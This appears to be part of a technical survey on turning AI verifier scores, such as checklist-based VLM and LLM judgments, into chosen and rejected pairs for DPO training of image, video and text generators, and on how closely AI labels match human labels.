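The share of conditions met counts every condition equally. The weighted share gives condition $k$ a weight $w_k$. The all-or-nothing score is 1 if every condition is met and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a generator makes four pictures for "two red mugs to the left of a blue bowl":

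- D shows exactly that.
- A has the right mugs and bowl, but the mugs are on the right.
- C has one red mug to the left of a white bowl.
- B has two red mugs and a blue plate, but no bowl.

The weighted column counts the position condition three times and every other condition once.

| Picture | Share, no dependencies | Share, with dependencies | Weighted, with dependencies | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
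| D | 6/6 | 6/6 | 8/8 | 1 |
| A | 5/6 | 5/6 | 5/8 | 0 |
| C | 4/6 | 4/6 | 6/8 | 0 |
| B | 4/6 | 3/6 | 3/8 | 0 |

B gets 4/6 in the first column and ties with C because the plate leads the verifier to wrongly answer "yes" to "Is the bowl blue?" DSG's dependency rule also counts the questions about the bowl's color and position as failed because the bowl is missing, so B drops to last. Every rule puts D first, but the order of A and C depends on how much weight position gets. The prompt doesn't specify that weight, so a developer who sets it adds their own preference.

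The plain share of conditions met also weights them implicitly, though nobody chose the weights. Three of the six conditions involve only the mugs, and with dependencies a missing bowl lowers the score by three points while a misplaced one lowers it by one. Ramos and colleagues instead weight each question by how definitely the prompt answers it, so vague questions count less. This raised the correlation with human ratings only from 0.668 to 0.671.

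A frozen model can also give each condition a probability instead of a zero or one. *UniEvo-VL* (2026) describes GenEval 2 as taking the geometric mean of these probabilities, which a single failure lowers more than it lowers an ordinary average. If five conditions each get 0.95 and one gets 0.05, the ordinary average is 0.80 and the geometric mean is 0.58.

### Is partial credit better than all-or-nothing?

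The all-or-nothing column can't rank A, B and C. Liu, Zhang and colleagues work out how often this happens. Let $q_k$ be the probability that a picture from the generator meets exactly $k$ of the $K$ conditions, and draw two pictures independently. They meet different numbers of conditions with probability $1-\sum_k q_k^2$. All-or-nothing can order them only if exactly one picture is perfect, which has probability $2q_K(1-q_K)$. So among pairs that differ, it orders this fraction correctly:

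$$\frac{2q_K(1-q_K)}{1-\sum_{k=0}^{K} q_k^2}$$

For example, suppose a prompt has three conditions, and a picture meets none, one, two or all three with probabilities 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2. The probability that exactly one of two pictures meets all three is $2 \times 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.32$. The probability that the two meet different numbers of conditions is $1 - (0.01 + 0.09 + 0.16 + 0.04) = 0.70$. All-or-nothing scoring therefore orders about 46% of the unequal pairs correctly, ties the other 54% and reverses none. With a long prompt that the generator almost never satisfies completely, nearly every pair would tie.

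Graded scores order 100% of the unequal pairs in this analysis by definition, because the proof assumes that the decomposition loses nothing, that every answer is correct, and that the number of conditions met is the true measure of quality. Someone who cares most about position would dispute the last assumption, as the order of A and C shows. The useful result is the number of pairs that all-or-nothing scoring leaves tied.

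The researchers also trained two versions of a verifier from Qwen3-VL-8B. One learned to give a single true-or-false verdict, and the other to split the prompt into conditions and report the share met. They tested both on ViVerBench, a benchmark that *Generative Universal Verifier as Multimodal Meta-Reasoner* (2025) introduced to measure how well models check visual results. The untrained VLM scored 0.654, the true-or-false version 0.672 and the graded version 0.684. The graded version's advantage was modest, and it did slightly worse than the untrained VLM on both physics categories.

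The difference was larger when the verifiers were used to train a generator. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium scored 0.66 on GenEval before this training, 0.68 after training with the true-or-false verifier, and 0.77 after training with the graded one. Neither verifier was an off-the-shelf VLM, though. On 200 individual questions, the untrained Qwen3-VL-8B agreed with human labels 67% of the time, and the trained graded verifier agreed 94% of the time. A project that asks the untrained model the same questions should not expect the same results.

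### How small errors add up

Larger VLMs do better without special training. Ban and colleagues measured per-question accuracies of 91.9% to 93.0% in *Arena-T2I Hard*, with about 18 questions per prompt. At 92%, the verifier makes an average of 1.4 mistakes per picture. If errors are independent, the chance that all 18 answers are right is $0.92^{18}$, or about 22%, so all-or-nothing scoring would fail a perfect picture almost four times out of five.

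A ranking can survive many of these mistakes because it depends only on the difference between two scores. If picture 1 meets $m_1$ conditions and the verifier's mistakes change its count by $e_1$, and likewise for picture 2, the measured difference is

$$(m_1 - m_2) + (e_1 - e_2)$$

When the verifier makes the same mistake on both pictures, $e_1 = e_2$ and the errors cancel.

Shared errors do not cancel when the pictures differ on the condition the verifier gets wrong. If the verifier answers "yes" to the position question for every picture, D and A both score 6/6 and the label between them is arbitrary. Consistent errors like this are more damaging than the verifier's per-question accuracy suggests.

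Errors that affect only one picture can reverse the order. Suppose the bowl in D is partly in shadow and the verifier answers "no" to "Is there a bowl?" The dependency rule, which protects against a wrong "yes" about a missing object, then fails the color and position questions as well. This single mistake lowers D's score to 3/6, below A and C.

Independent errors affect the ranking less when the gap between the pictures is larger. Suppose one picture meets all 18 conditions and the other meets 17, and each answer has an 8% chance of being wrong, with no dependencies. The share of conditions judged met then ranks the better picture higher about 59% of the time, lower about 20% of the time, and equal about 22% of the time. If the second picture meets only 13 conditions, the better picture ranks higher about 99% of the time.

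The same calculation shows an advantage of all-or-nothing scoring that the proof for graded scores leaves out. In the 18-against-17 case, all-or-nothing scoring ties about 77% of pairs, but it orders about 94% of the rest correctly, compared with 75% for the share. With an imperfect verifier, partial credit yields more labels, but a larger fraction of them can be wrong. All-or-nothing scoring has this advantage only if the generator produces some perfect pictures, since otherwise almost no pictures pass.

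In practice, some errors are probably shared and others independent. Ban and colleagues labeled one picture per prompt, so their accuracy figure doesn't measure how often a verifier repeats a mistake on a second picture. They also send all the questions for a picture in one call, where one answer may influence the next. The single call was slightly more accurate and much cheaper than 18 separate calls.

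Asking more questions does not reliably make the score more accurate. When Liu, Zhang and colleagues told their trained verifier how many questions to write, its overall score was off by an average of 0.083 with up to 10 questions, 0.039 with 11 to 20, and 0.072 with 21 to 30. The longest lists contained repeated and irrelevant questions, such as whether an apple is a fruit. A checklist also helps some verifiers more than others. In *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), which deals with text, checking requirements separately instead of judging the whole response at once helped most when the verifier was noisy and less when it was stronger.

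Rankings of generators are much steadier than rankings of individual pictures, because averaging over many prompts removes much of the noise. In *KnowVis* (2026), the leading generator stayed first and the order changed only slightly after people corrected a verifier's errors on 50 pictures from five generators. When Ban and colleagues changed the decomposer, the average scores of eleven generators had a correlation of 0.991 with the originals, and no generator moved by more than one place. A preference pair compares two individual pictures without this averaging, so a verifier that ranks generators well may still mislabel many pairs.

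## How do scores become chosen and rejected pairs?

The conventional way to build a preference pair is to take the highest-scoring output for a prompt as the chosen one and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one. The whole procedure is short:

1. Sample $K$ outputs from the generator for each prompt.
2. Have the verifier score each output.
3. Mark the output with the highest score as chosen, $y_w$, and the one with the lowest as rejected, $y_l$.
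4. Discard the pair if the scores are tied or nearly tied, meaning that $S(y_w) - S(y_l)$ is less than a margin $m$.
5. Train the generator on the remaining pairs with DPO.
6. If there is time and money, go back to step 1 with the updated generator.

When the four pictures for "two red mugs to the left of a blue bowl" are scored with dependencies, D meets all 6 conditions. A has the mugs on the wrong side and meets 5, C has one mug and a white bowl and meets 4, and B has no bowl and meets 3. D therefore becomes the chosen output and B the rejected one, and the procedure does not use A or C.

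Now suppose the verifier makes two mistakes. It overlooks the second mug in D, lowering D's score to 5, and accepts the position of the mugs in A, raising A's score to 6. A becomes the chosen output, although it fails a condition. A is still better than B, so this isn't a preference reversal. Training on this pair usefully pushes the generator toward including a bowl, which A has and B doesn't, but also toward putting the mugs on the right. D, the only correct picture of the four, is no longer in the training data.

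Some projects keep every pair with a large enough score gap, instead of only the best and worst pictures. Four pictures make six pairs. With the two mistakes, five of the six are still in the right order, and only A over D is reversed. Requiring a gap of two conditions removes that reversal, but it also removes two correct pairs, D over C and C over B. Keeping more pairs also means that some chosen pictures are poor. In C over B, the chosen picture has one mug and a white bowl, so the generator learns to favor a picture that people wouldn't want.

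### Two early image pipelines

*AGFSync* (An, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) applied this procedure to images without human labels. ChatGPT wrote about 45,800 prompts, and Gemini Pro turned each one into questions whose correct answer was yes. The generator, a version of Stable Diffusion, made eight pictures per prompt, and BLIP-2, an early VLM, answered the questions about each picture. Each picture's score combined the share of correct answers with a CLIP score, which measures how well a picture matches a text, and a score from a model that predicts visual appeal. The researchers used the highest-scoring of the eight pictures as chosen and the lowest-scoring as rejected, without requiring a minimum margin between their scores, and trained the generator on these pairs with DPO.

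The total score is a weighted sum of the question score (0.35), the CLIP score (0.55) and the visual appeal score (0.1), each on a scale from 0 to 100. The questions probably have more influence than these weights suggest. If a prompt has ten questions, one more correct answer adds 3.5 points to the total. The CLIP scores would have to differ by more than 6 points to cancel that, and the average CLIP score was only about 27, with or without training.

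*DreamSync* (Sun, Fu and colleagues, 2023), a slightly older method, does not train on rejected outputs. It also samples eight pictures and has BLIP-2 answer questions about them. A picture passes if at least 90% of the answers are right and its visual appeal is above a threshold. The method keeps the most appealing picture that passes and fine-tunes the generator to reproduce it, as if it were an ordinary captioned image. The researchers ran three rounds of this, each starting from the updated generator.

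An and colleagues compared the methods on TIFA's benchmark:

| Generator and training | Correct answers (%) | Visual appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, untuned | 76.6 | 44.6 |
| with DPOK (reinforcement learning) | 76.4 | 46.5 |
| with DDPO (reinforcement learning) | 76.7 | 43.5 |
| with DreamSync | 77.6 | 44.9 |
| with AGFSync | 77.9 | 47.9 |
| SDXL, untuned | 82.0 | 60.9 |
| with DreamSync | 83.1 | 64.1 |
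| with AGFSync | 83.3 | 65.2 |

The gains in faithfulness were small, and adding rejected pictures made little difference. BLIP-2 also answered the test questions, so part of the improvement could have been specific to BLIP-2's scoring. Sun and colleagues checked this by having another VLM, PaLI, answer the questions about SDXL's pictures, and SDXL's score still rose from 90.1 to 92.0. Human raters, who answered about eight questions on each of 1,060 pictures, found 70.9% of the conditions met before training and 74.3% after. These results showed that an AI verifier could improve an image generator without human labels, though the models are all now several generations old.

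### How many candidates?

Sampling more outputs for a prompt raises the chance that at least one is faithful to it. If a share $\delta$ of the generator's outputs are faithful, and the outputs are independent, the chance of getting at least one faithful output in $K$ samples is $1-(1-\delta)^K$. Sun and colleagues put $\delta$ at roughly 0.1 to 0.2 for the generators of the time. At 0.1, the chance is 34% with four pictures and 57% with eight. At 0.2, it is 59% with four and 83% with eight.

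The candidates also have to differ, or their scores will tie. An and colleagues added random noise to the numerical form of the prompt to get more varied pictures. They warn that too much noise can make the pictures less relevant to the prompt.

Beyond a certain point, sampling more candidates can make the trained model worse. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested four text models. They sampled between 5 and 200 answers per prompt, scored them with a reward model, and paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one. None of the four models improved steadily as the number of answers grew, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct got clearly worse.

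The choice of rejected answer affects how well the trained model performs. The researchers drew 200 answers per prompt and paired answers from different points in the distribution of scores, which gave 21 kinds of pair and 84 trained models. The rejected answers that worked best usually scored about two standard deviations below the average, which is low but not the lowest of the 200. When the chosen answer scored two standard deviations above the average, Llama-3-8B-Instruct won 48.2% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following, about 3 points more than when the best answer was paired with the worst. Pairs of best and worst also gave the lowest training loss of the six kinds the researchers tracked, so the two answers may have been too easy to tell apart.

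Their remedy is to reject the lowest-scoring of five randomly selected answers and choose the highest-scoring of all the sampled answers. With this rule, sampling more answers generally helped, up to 200. They describe the worst of five as a substitute for an answer scoring two standard deviations below the average. But if scores follow a normal distribution, the worst of five is on average only about 1.2 standard deviations below, so the benefit may come mainly from avoiding extremes. Checklist scores can't fall below zero and often tie, which could weaken the effect for images.

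### How large a margin?

A margin is useful because small differences in score are often mistakes. In the earlier example of two pictures that meet 18 and 17 of 18 conditions, with an 8% error rate, raising the minimum gap has this effect:

| Minimum gap in measured score | Pairs kept | Kept pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 condition (drop ties only) | 78% | 75% |
| 2 conditions | 41% | 82% |
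| 3 conditions | 17% | 88% |

These pairs are nearly the hardest to order correctly. In a real set of candidates, many of the pairs that meet the margin have a larger true gap than these, so more of them are in the right order.

A margin helps much less when errors are not independent. If the verifier misses the bowl in D, for example, D loses three conditions under the dependency rule. A then beats D by two, so the reversed pair passes a margin of two. A verifier with a consistent bias can just as easily produce large gaps in the wrong direction.

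A rule can also require the chosen output to be good in absolute terms. The *LongCat-Image Technical Report* (2025), which documents the training of an image generator, describes such a rule for human grades from 1 to 5. The team discarded every picture with a grade of 3, used those with 4 or 5 as chosen, and used those with 1 or 2 as rejected. This guarantees a gap of at least two grades and prevents a poor picture from being chosen just because the others were worse.

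### What if every candidate fails?

If all the pictures for a prompt lack a bowl, the best-against-worst rule still produces a pair, and the chosen picture has no bowl. This matters more if training depends mainly on the quality of the chosen half of the pair. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, find that it does. In their experiments on text models, better chosen answers consistently improved the result, while the quality of the rejected answers had little effect.

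They also derive the generator that DPO aims for:

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $\pi_w(y \mid x)$ is how often output $y$ is chosen for prompt $x$, and $\pi_l(y \mid x)$ is how often it is rejected. The starting generator is $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ is the constant from the DPO loss. Training favors outputs that are more common among the chosen than among the rejected. If every candidate puts the mugs on the right of the bowl, the chosen and rejected pictures don't differ in position, so the pairs provide no training signal for moving the mugs.

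The formula assumes that the chosen and rejected outputs are independent draws, which isn't quite true of the best and worst from one batch. Pan and colleagues also prove that an output missing from the data receives no training signal. This holds less strictly for real generators because their outputs share parameters, so learning to place a cup correctly may help with mugs. Still, a generator is unlikely to learn a condition that none of its examples meets.

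These findings seem to conflict with those of Xiao, Ye and colleagues, who found that the rejected answer mattered a lot. The quality gap between the chosen and rejected answers accounts for much of the conflict. When they paired a chosen answer two standard deviations above the average with a rejected answer one standard deviation above it, the win rate fell to 34.6%. Pan and colleagues also expect a model to learn little when the two answers are too similar in quality. The rejected answer has to be clearly worse than the chosen one, but beyond that its exact quality matters less.

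The simplest way to handle a prompt with no good candidate is to drop it, as Sun and colleagues did. Of their 28,250 starting prompts, little more than a quarter had a picture that passed in the first round, and more did in later rounds as the generator improved. The drawback of dropping prompts is that the generator never trains on the ones that are hardest for it.

The chosen output can also come from a source other than the model being trained. In *Do Understanding and Generation Fight?* (2026), the chosen output is a real photograph, and the rejected one is a picture that Janus-Pro-7B, a model that both reads and generates images, made from the photograph's caption. The researchers kept a pair only if CLIP scored the photograph as the better match for the caption, which left 288 of about 400 pairs. Training on these pairs did not measurably improve the model's pictures, and neither did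 training on pairs in which both pictures were generated. With so few pairs, this result is weak evidence about the method in general.

### Keeping the two outputs alike

Pictures sampled separately differ in much more than the condition that decides the label. D might have a wooden table and morning light, and B a marble counter. The label doesn't show which difference decided it, so the generator may learn to prefer wooden tables. Irrelevant differences should average out, but that takes many pairs.

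*D-Fusion* (Hu, Zhang and Kuang, 2025) reduces these differences by making a third picture. The method starts with a good and a poor picture for the same prompt, and uses the generator's internal attention maps to find where the good picture shows the objects in the prompt. It then generates a new picture from the poor one's random noise, using the good one's internal features in those areas. The new picture looks much like the poor one but follows the prompt better, and the two form a pair. The method also saves each intermediate step of the new picture, which an ordinary photo editor can't supply. Some training methods need those steps, but the form of Diffusion-DPO described earlier needs only the finished pictures.

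*Di3PO* (Reddy, Malhi and colleagues, 2026) builds matching pairs from the start to teach an image generator to spell. The method randomly changes about 20% of the characters in a word, turning "TASTE" into "TASTN", for example. Gemini 2.5 describes a background, and Imagen 3, Google's image generator, draws one wide picture with two panels that share it. The left panel shows the correct word and the right panel shows the misspelled one. A program then cuts the picture in two, and the left half becomes the chosen output and the right half the rejected one.

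The benefit shows up in the gradient, the direction in which training changes the generator. If $E(y)$ is the generator's error in predicting the noise added to picture $y$, the gradient of the Diffusion-DPO loss is roughly

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} \approx w\,\big[\nabla_\theta E(y_w) - \nabla_\theta E(y_l)\big]$$

where $w$ is a positive weight. Both pictures get the same added noise. Wherever their backgrounds match, the two terms are nearly equal and cancel, so most of the update comes from the letters. The cancellation isn't exact, because the generator's prediction for one part of a picture also depends on the rest.

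Gemini 2.5, the verifier, then checks that the backgrounds match, both halves contain text, and the two texts differ slightly. The researchers keep a pair only if it passes with a confidence above a threshold such as 70 out of 100. The *Di3PO* supplement gives examples of rejected pairs, including panels with no text, backgrounds in different colors, and the word "REIGN" spelled identically in both halves.

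The instructions to Imagen determine which half is labeled better, so the verifier can't introduce errors by picking the wrong half. But the checking instructions don't include the correct word, so if Imagen swapped the halves, drawing "TASTN" on the left and "TASTE" on the right, the pair could pass with its labels reversed.

The researchers trained SDXL on 300 such pairs and tested it on 2,000 new prompts. Word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number requested, fell from 0.72 to 0.65. Ordinary DPO, using pairs with different backgrounds, raised it to 0.74. Fine-tuning on the chosen pictures alone left it at 0.72, so imitating Imagen's better pictures can't explain the improvement. The rejected pictures clearly helped here, whereas they added little in the comparison between AGFSync and DreamSync. A rejected picture is probably most informative when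 it differs from the chosen one in a single respect.

Matching conflicts with using a margin. A picture identical to D except for the position of the mugs would be an ideal partner for teaching position, but the two differ by only one condition, so a margin of two would discard them. A margin makes sense when the label depends on an unreliable score. Developers who create the difference themselves already know which output should be chosen and can use the verifier to confirm that the difference is there. *FocusDPO* (2025) takes this approach with pictures of particular people or objects, damaging selected areas of a good picture to make the rejected one.

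### Pairs for video

Generating each candidate video takes a lot of compute. *Golden Anchor for Video Generation* (Xu, Shao and colleagues, 2026) deals with systems that first generate a still image, called the anchor, and then animate it. Its method, Golden Anchor Learning, trains only the image generator but labels the images based on the videos made from them.

For each of 12,354 prompts, the image generator makes four anchor images. A frozen video generator, HunyuanVideo-1.5, animates each anchor once, and VideoReward, a frozen reward model, scores the clip. If one clip scores at least 0.05 higher than another, its anchor becomes the chosen image and the other anchor the rejected one. The method keeps all such pairs.

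Four anchors make six pairs, or 74,124 in total. The margin of 0.05 left 52,084, and a margin of 0.20 would have left 11,672. It is there because the same anchor can produce a better or worse clip by chance, and each one gets only a single try. Suppose the rejected anchor is in fact better by an amount $g$, and chance moves each score by a typical amount $\nu$. Under standard assumptions about the noise, the probability of keeping the pair with the wrong label is at most

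$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{(m+g)^2}{4\nu^2}\right)$$

When $g$ is close to zero, a margin of $2\nu$ limits this probability to 37%, and a margin of $4\nu$ limits it to 2%. The bound covers only random variation in rendering, not cases where VideoReward itself prefers the wrong kind of clip. The researchers didn't train with different margins, so we don't know whether 0.05 is a good choice.

Labeling the anchors by their videos led to better videos than labeling them by image scores. An anchor's scores for beauty and quality barely predicted how good its video would be. When the researchers used image scores to label the same anchors, training gave sharper images, but the average VideoReward score on HunyuanVideo-1.5 fell from −0.01 to −0.53. With video labels, it rose to 0.13. The average on VBench, a set of video quality tests, also rose by 3% to 8% across four video generators, three of which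 were not used for labeling. The largest gain came from the smallest test, which had 50 prompts and one clip per prompt.

Golden Anchor Learning builds pairs much as a checklist project does, but its labels come from a learned reward model instead of a list of conditions. A higher score from that model didn't always mean a better video. When the researchers removed an add-on that stabilizes the image generator during training, the VideoReward score rose further, but the videos had less motion than before training.

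*PhysCorr* (Wang, Wang and Li, 2025) uses a reward model with two parts. One measures how consistent objects look from frame to frame. The other is a checklist of two questions about the physics of the scene, an easier one followed by a harder one, which a small VLM answers. On the checklist, a video gets 0 if the first answer is wrong, 0.5 if only the second is wrong, and 1 if both are right. The researchers weighted the two parts using human ratings of 3,000 videos, so the method still depends on human labels. They generated four videos for each of 108 prompts and paired the highest-scoring video with the lowest-scoring one.

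Instead of dropping close pairs, they give pairs different weights in training. They describe the weight as larger for pairs with a bigger gap. By their formula, however, it depends on how rare the two scores are:

$$w = \left(\frac{b}{\hat p(s_w)\,\hat p(s_l)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Here $\hat p(s)$ is how common score $s$ is among all the videos, $b$ is a scaling constant, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the effect. Two videos with similar but unusual scores would get a large weight, even though their order is uncertain. On VBench-2.0, which includes tests of physical realism, the score for mechanics rose from 65.6 to 67.1 for one video generator and from 60.9 to 62.6 for another. Most other changes were similarly small.

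### Pairs or direct reinforcement learning?

Online reinforcement learning uses the verifier's scores to update the generator after each new batch of outputs, without forming pairs, as in the PromptEcho experiments.

Computing time is a strong reason to use pairs when outputs are slow to generate. HunyuanVideo-1.5 takes about five minutes to render a clip on one consumer graphics card, so the 49,416 clips for Golden Anchor Learning took roughly 4,100 hours. Xu and colleagues generated the clips once and reused them to compare several ways of labeling, whereas online training would have needed new clips throughout. A fixed set of pairs also lets people inspect the labels before training starts, while an online verifier's mistakes affect the generator immediately.

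On the other hand, fixed pairs go out of date. Once the generator reliably draws the bowl, it learns little from pairs about missing bowls, and the data contain no examples of whatever it now gets wrong. A pair also records only which output scored higher, while an online method can use the size of the difference. The two reinforcement learning methods in the table above had lower shares of correct answers than AGFSync and DreamSync, although DPOK scored higher than DreamSync on visual appeal. Both methods date from 2023, so their results are weak evidence about current ones.

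Repeating the procedure with the updated generator provides new mistakes to learn from, but each round requires sampling and scoring everything again. Sun and colleagues stopped after three rounds because the gains were shrinking.

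## Do AI labels match human labels for text?

Researchers compare AI labels for text with human labels in two ways. They count how often the verifier picks the same output as a person, or they train one generator on each set of labels and ask people which generator's outputs are better. The two tests can give different results, because a generator can improve even when many of the labels it learned from are wrong. The verifiers in this work are language models that read only text.

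### Which labels stayed human in Constitutional AI

Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI in 2022. Liu, Shi and Sun describe two stages of training. In the first, a model that was already helpful answered prompts, criticized its answers using a written list of principles, and revised them. Developers then fine-tuned the model on the revisions. In the second stage, the model wrote two answers to each prompt, and an AI evaluator chose the better one. Those choices became training data for a reward model.

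The AI evaluator labeled only harmlessness. People supplied the preferences about helpfulness and wrote the principles. Two later papers therefore describe the project in ways that seem to conflict but are both correct. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *HRLAIF*, note that the project used no human labels to identify harmful outputs. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, say that the project's reward model learned from a hybrid of human and AI preferences. Because people and the AI labeled different things, the project couldn't show whether AI labels were as good as human ones.

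### A head-to-head comparison

Lee and colleagues at Google ran that test in work first released in 2023. They took existing datasets in which people had compared pairs of outputs and had an AI label the same pairs. They trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels, then used each to train a generator from the same starting model. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, giving helpful replies in a conversation, and giving harmless replies.

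The verifier was PaLM 2 Large, an off-the-shelf model much bigger than the generator, PaLM 2 Extra-Small. Its prompt gave instructions, sometimes a few worked examples, and then the text with two numbered candidates. The prompt ended with "Preferred Response=", and the researchers used the probabilities of the tokens "1" and "2" as the label, so a label could be split 60–40 between the candidates. They ran each pair in both orders and averaged the results. For summaries and helpful replies, the best prompt asked the verifier to explain its reasoning before choosing.

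People then ranked the outputs of the trained generators, with no ties allowed. The table shows how often they preferred the generator named first.

| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful replies |
|---|---|---|
| AI labels vs. starting model | 71% | 63% |
| Human labels vs. starting model | 73% | 64% |
| AI labels vs. human labels | 50% | 52% |
| AI labels from a small verifier vs. starting model | 68% | – |
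| Small verifier's score used directly vs. starting model | 74% | 66% |

The differences between AI and human labels in the first three rows are not statistically significant. For harmlessness, people judged each reply separately because many pairs were equally safe. They rated as harmless 88% of replies from the model trained on AI labels, 76% from the model trained on human labels, and 64% from the starting model. The advantage of AI labels over human labels was statistically significant.

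The two sets of labels still differed a lot. On a sample of pairs, the verifier with its best prompt matched the human label 78% of the time for summaries, 72% for harmless replies and 69% for helpful ones. Although almost a third of the labels for helpful replies disagreed, people liked the two generators about equally. Many of the disagreements may have been over pairs whose two responses were similar in quality, where either label does little harm.

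The small verifier in the fourth row was the same size as the generator. A model of that size matched human labels on only 62.7% of summary pairs, but the generator trained with the small verifier did nearly as well as the one trained with the large verifier (68% versus 71%, a difference that was not significant). However, when the researchers trained two generators that differed only in how well the AI labels matched human ones, the better-matched labels gave a significantly better generator.

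The method in the last row skips the reward model. Instead, the small verifier grades each new output from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning, and the reward is the probability-weighted average grade. In 60% of comparisons, people preferred this method's summaries to those from the version that used the same small verifier to train a reward model. The researchers suggest that the reward model became less reliable as the generator changed. For helpful replies, the verifier and the starting generator were the same model, so the model improved using only its own grades.

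The researchers estimated that AI labeling cost less than a tenth as much as human labeling. Combining AI and human feedback did no better than using human feedback alone.

These models are several generations old, but equally direct tests with current models are hard to find. The 2026 survey by Liu, Shi and Sun still cites this paper as evidence that AI feedback can match human feedback on summaries and dialogue. Newer verifiers probably agree with people more often, since agreement on summaries rose with model size, from 62.7% to 73.8% to 78.0% across three sizes of PaLM 2.

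### Where agreement breaks down

Summaries and conversation rarely have one correct answer. Li and colleagues, at Tencent, looked at a wider range of tasks and found that AI labels were much worse on some of them. They had ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5, label answers to 18,500 prompts in Chinese and English, with nine answers per prompt. People then checked 500 pairs from each main category. These figures leave out ties:

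| Type of prompt | Correct labels, ChatGPT alone | Correct labels, with answer checking |
|---|---|---|
| Open question answering | 78% | 78% |
| Math | 56% | 80% |
| Multiple choice | 48% | 82% |
| Reasoning, reading comprehension, summaries | 57% | 57% |
| All | 59% | 68% |

ChatGPT's labels for multiple-choice questions had an accuracy close to the 50% expected from guessing, so they carried almost no information about which answer was better. ChatGPT could not always solve the problem itself, and it tended to reward answers that were more detailed and better presented.

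The generator learned the same preference. After training on ChatGPT's labels, its answers had a win ratio of 58% against the starting model's in human comparisons. But the share of answers that people judged acceptable on their own, meaning honest, harmless and helpful, fell from 62.9% to 58.3%, and to 54.6% late in training. In one example, a user asked for the next line of a classical Chinese poem. The starting model gave it, while the trained model added a long commentary that described the poem inaccurately.

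The test had only 240 prompts, so the drop to 58.3% is a difference of 11 answers. The decline was clearer on standard benchmarks, where the average score on four tests of knowledge, math and coding fell from 47.3 to 39.4 after 360 training steps.

Since people preferred a generator that was getting less reliable, the equal win rates in the earlier comparison don't prove that AI and human labels produce equally correct outputs. Lee and colleagues also had people rate 70 pairs of summaries for accuracy, coverage and coherence, and found no significant difference. But the sample was small, and errors in a summary are easier to spot than errors in a math problem.

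The right-hand column of the table results from Li and colleagues' remedy. For math and multiple-choice prompts, ChatGPT first compares each final answer with a known correct one. The method then ranks any correct answer above any wrong one. ChatGPT compares the reasoning only when both answers are correct, and the method forms no preference between two wrong answers. "Hybrid" in the method's full name refers to these stages, not to a mix of human and AI labels, although someone has to supply the correct answers.

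With these labels, the share of acceptable answers rose to 65.0%, five more acceptable answers than the starting model gave, and the win ratio was still 57%. The benchmark average after 360 steps was 47.3, the same as before training. Checking raised the cost of labeling nine answers from 0.32 to 0.35 yuan, while human labels cost 6.3 yuan for a single pair.

### Writing a checklist for each prompt

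Most prompts don't have an answer key, but another way to guide the verifier is to tell it which qualities to grade. UltraFeedback, a large dataset of AI labels from 2023, uses the same four qualities for every prompt: instruction following, helpfulness, truthfulness and honesty. The verifier grades each output from 1 to 5 on each quality, and the method averages the grades.

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) replaces the fixed qualities with a list of yes/no conditions for each prompt, much like the decomposition of image prompts. The method is called reinforcement learning from checklist feedback, although it trains with DPO. The researchers made checklists for 130,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

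They tried two ways of writing the lists. In the direct method, a language model reads the prompt and lists its requirements. In the candidate-based method, four models of different sizes, some of them weak, first answer the prompt. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, then reads their answers and lists the ways an answer could fail. It also gives each item on the list an importance weight from 0 to 100.

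The researchers compared the lists for 50 prompts by hand and preferred the candidate-based list for 56% of prompts and the direct list for 38%. They also rated 90% of the candidate-based conditions atomic, compared with 68% of the direct ones. It is less clear whether flawed answers help the model find more of the requirements. The researchers found the candidate-based lists more comprehensive, but GPT-4o, which checked lists for 500 prompts, found them slightly less comprehensive.

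To make a preference pair, the generator writes two answers. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct is also the verifier. It grades each answer on each condition 25 times, from 0 to 100, and the method averages the grades. For conditions that code can check exactly, such as how often a letter appears, the model also writes a small program that returns 0 or 100. The score for that condition is the average of the program's result and the verifier's average grade. An answer's total score is the average of its condition scores, weighted by importance.

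Suppose the prompt asks for a warm birthday message of under 40 words. The length condition has a weight of 100 and the warmth condition 60. Every list also includes a general condition, with a weight of 100, that the answer should address the request directly and in a suitable tone. The researchers added it because early versions of the generator sometimes described an answer instead of giving one.

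| | Length: verifier | Length: program | Warmth | General condition | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message A, 52 words | 70 | 0 | 95 | 90 | 70.0 |
| Message B, 31 words | 80 | 100 | 70 | 90 | 85.4 |

Message B becomes the chosen output. Without the program, A would have scored 83.5 and B 81.5, so A would have been chosen even though it broke the word limit.

For each pair, the method then finds the condition on which the two answers differ most. In this example, that is length, with a gap of 55 points. The method keeps the 40% of pairs with the largest such gaps, so a pair with close total scores can stay in the data if its answers differ clearly on one condition.

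### Did the checklists work better?

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on preference pairs labeled in several ways. For the reward models Skywork and ArmoRM, they kept the 40% of pairs with the largest gaps in reward. "Four fixed qualities" is UltraFeedback's grading method. "Verifier without a checklist" uses the same 72-billion-parameter model and also averages 25 grades, but each grade is for the whole answer.

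| Source of labels | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 75.0 | 78.1 | 82.6 | 51.3 | 36.2 |
| Skywork | 75.8 | 82.0 | 79.4 | 55.1 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM | 73.8 | 83.5 | 81.2 | 50.8 | 38.1 |
| Four fixed qualities | 71.5 | 80.0 | 80.8 | 52.8 | 38.7 |
| Verifier without a checklist | 73.0 | 76.1 | 81.5 | 51.0 | 33.4 |
| Checklist | 77.3 | 84.1 | 84.4 | 54.6 | 37.1 |

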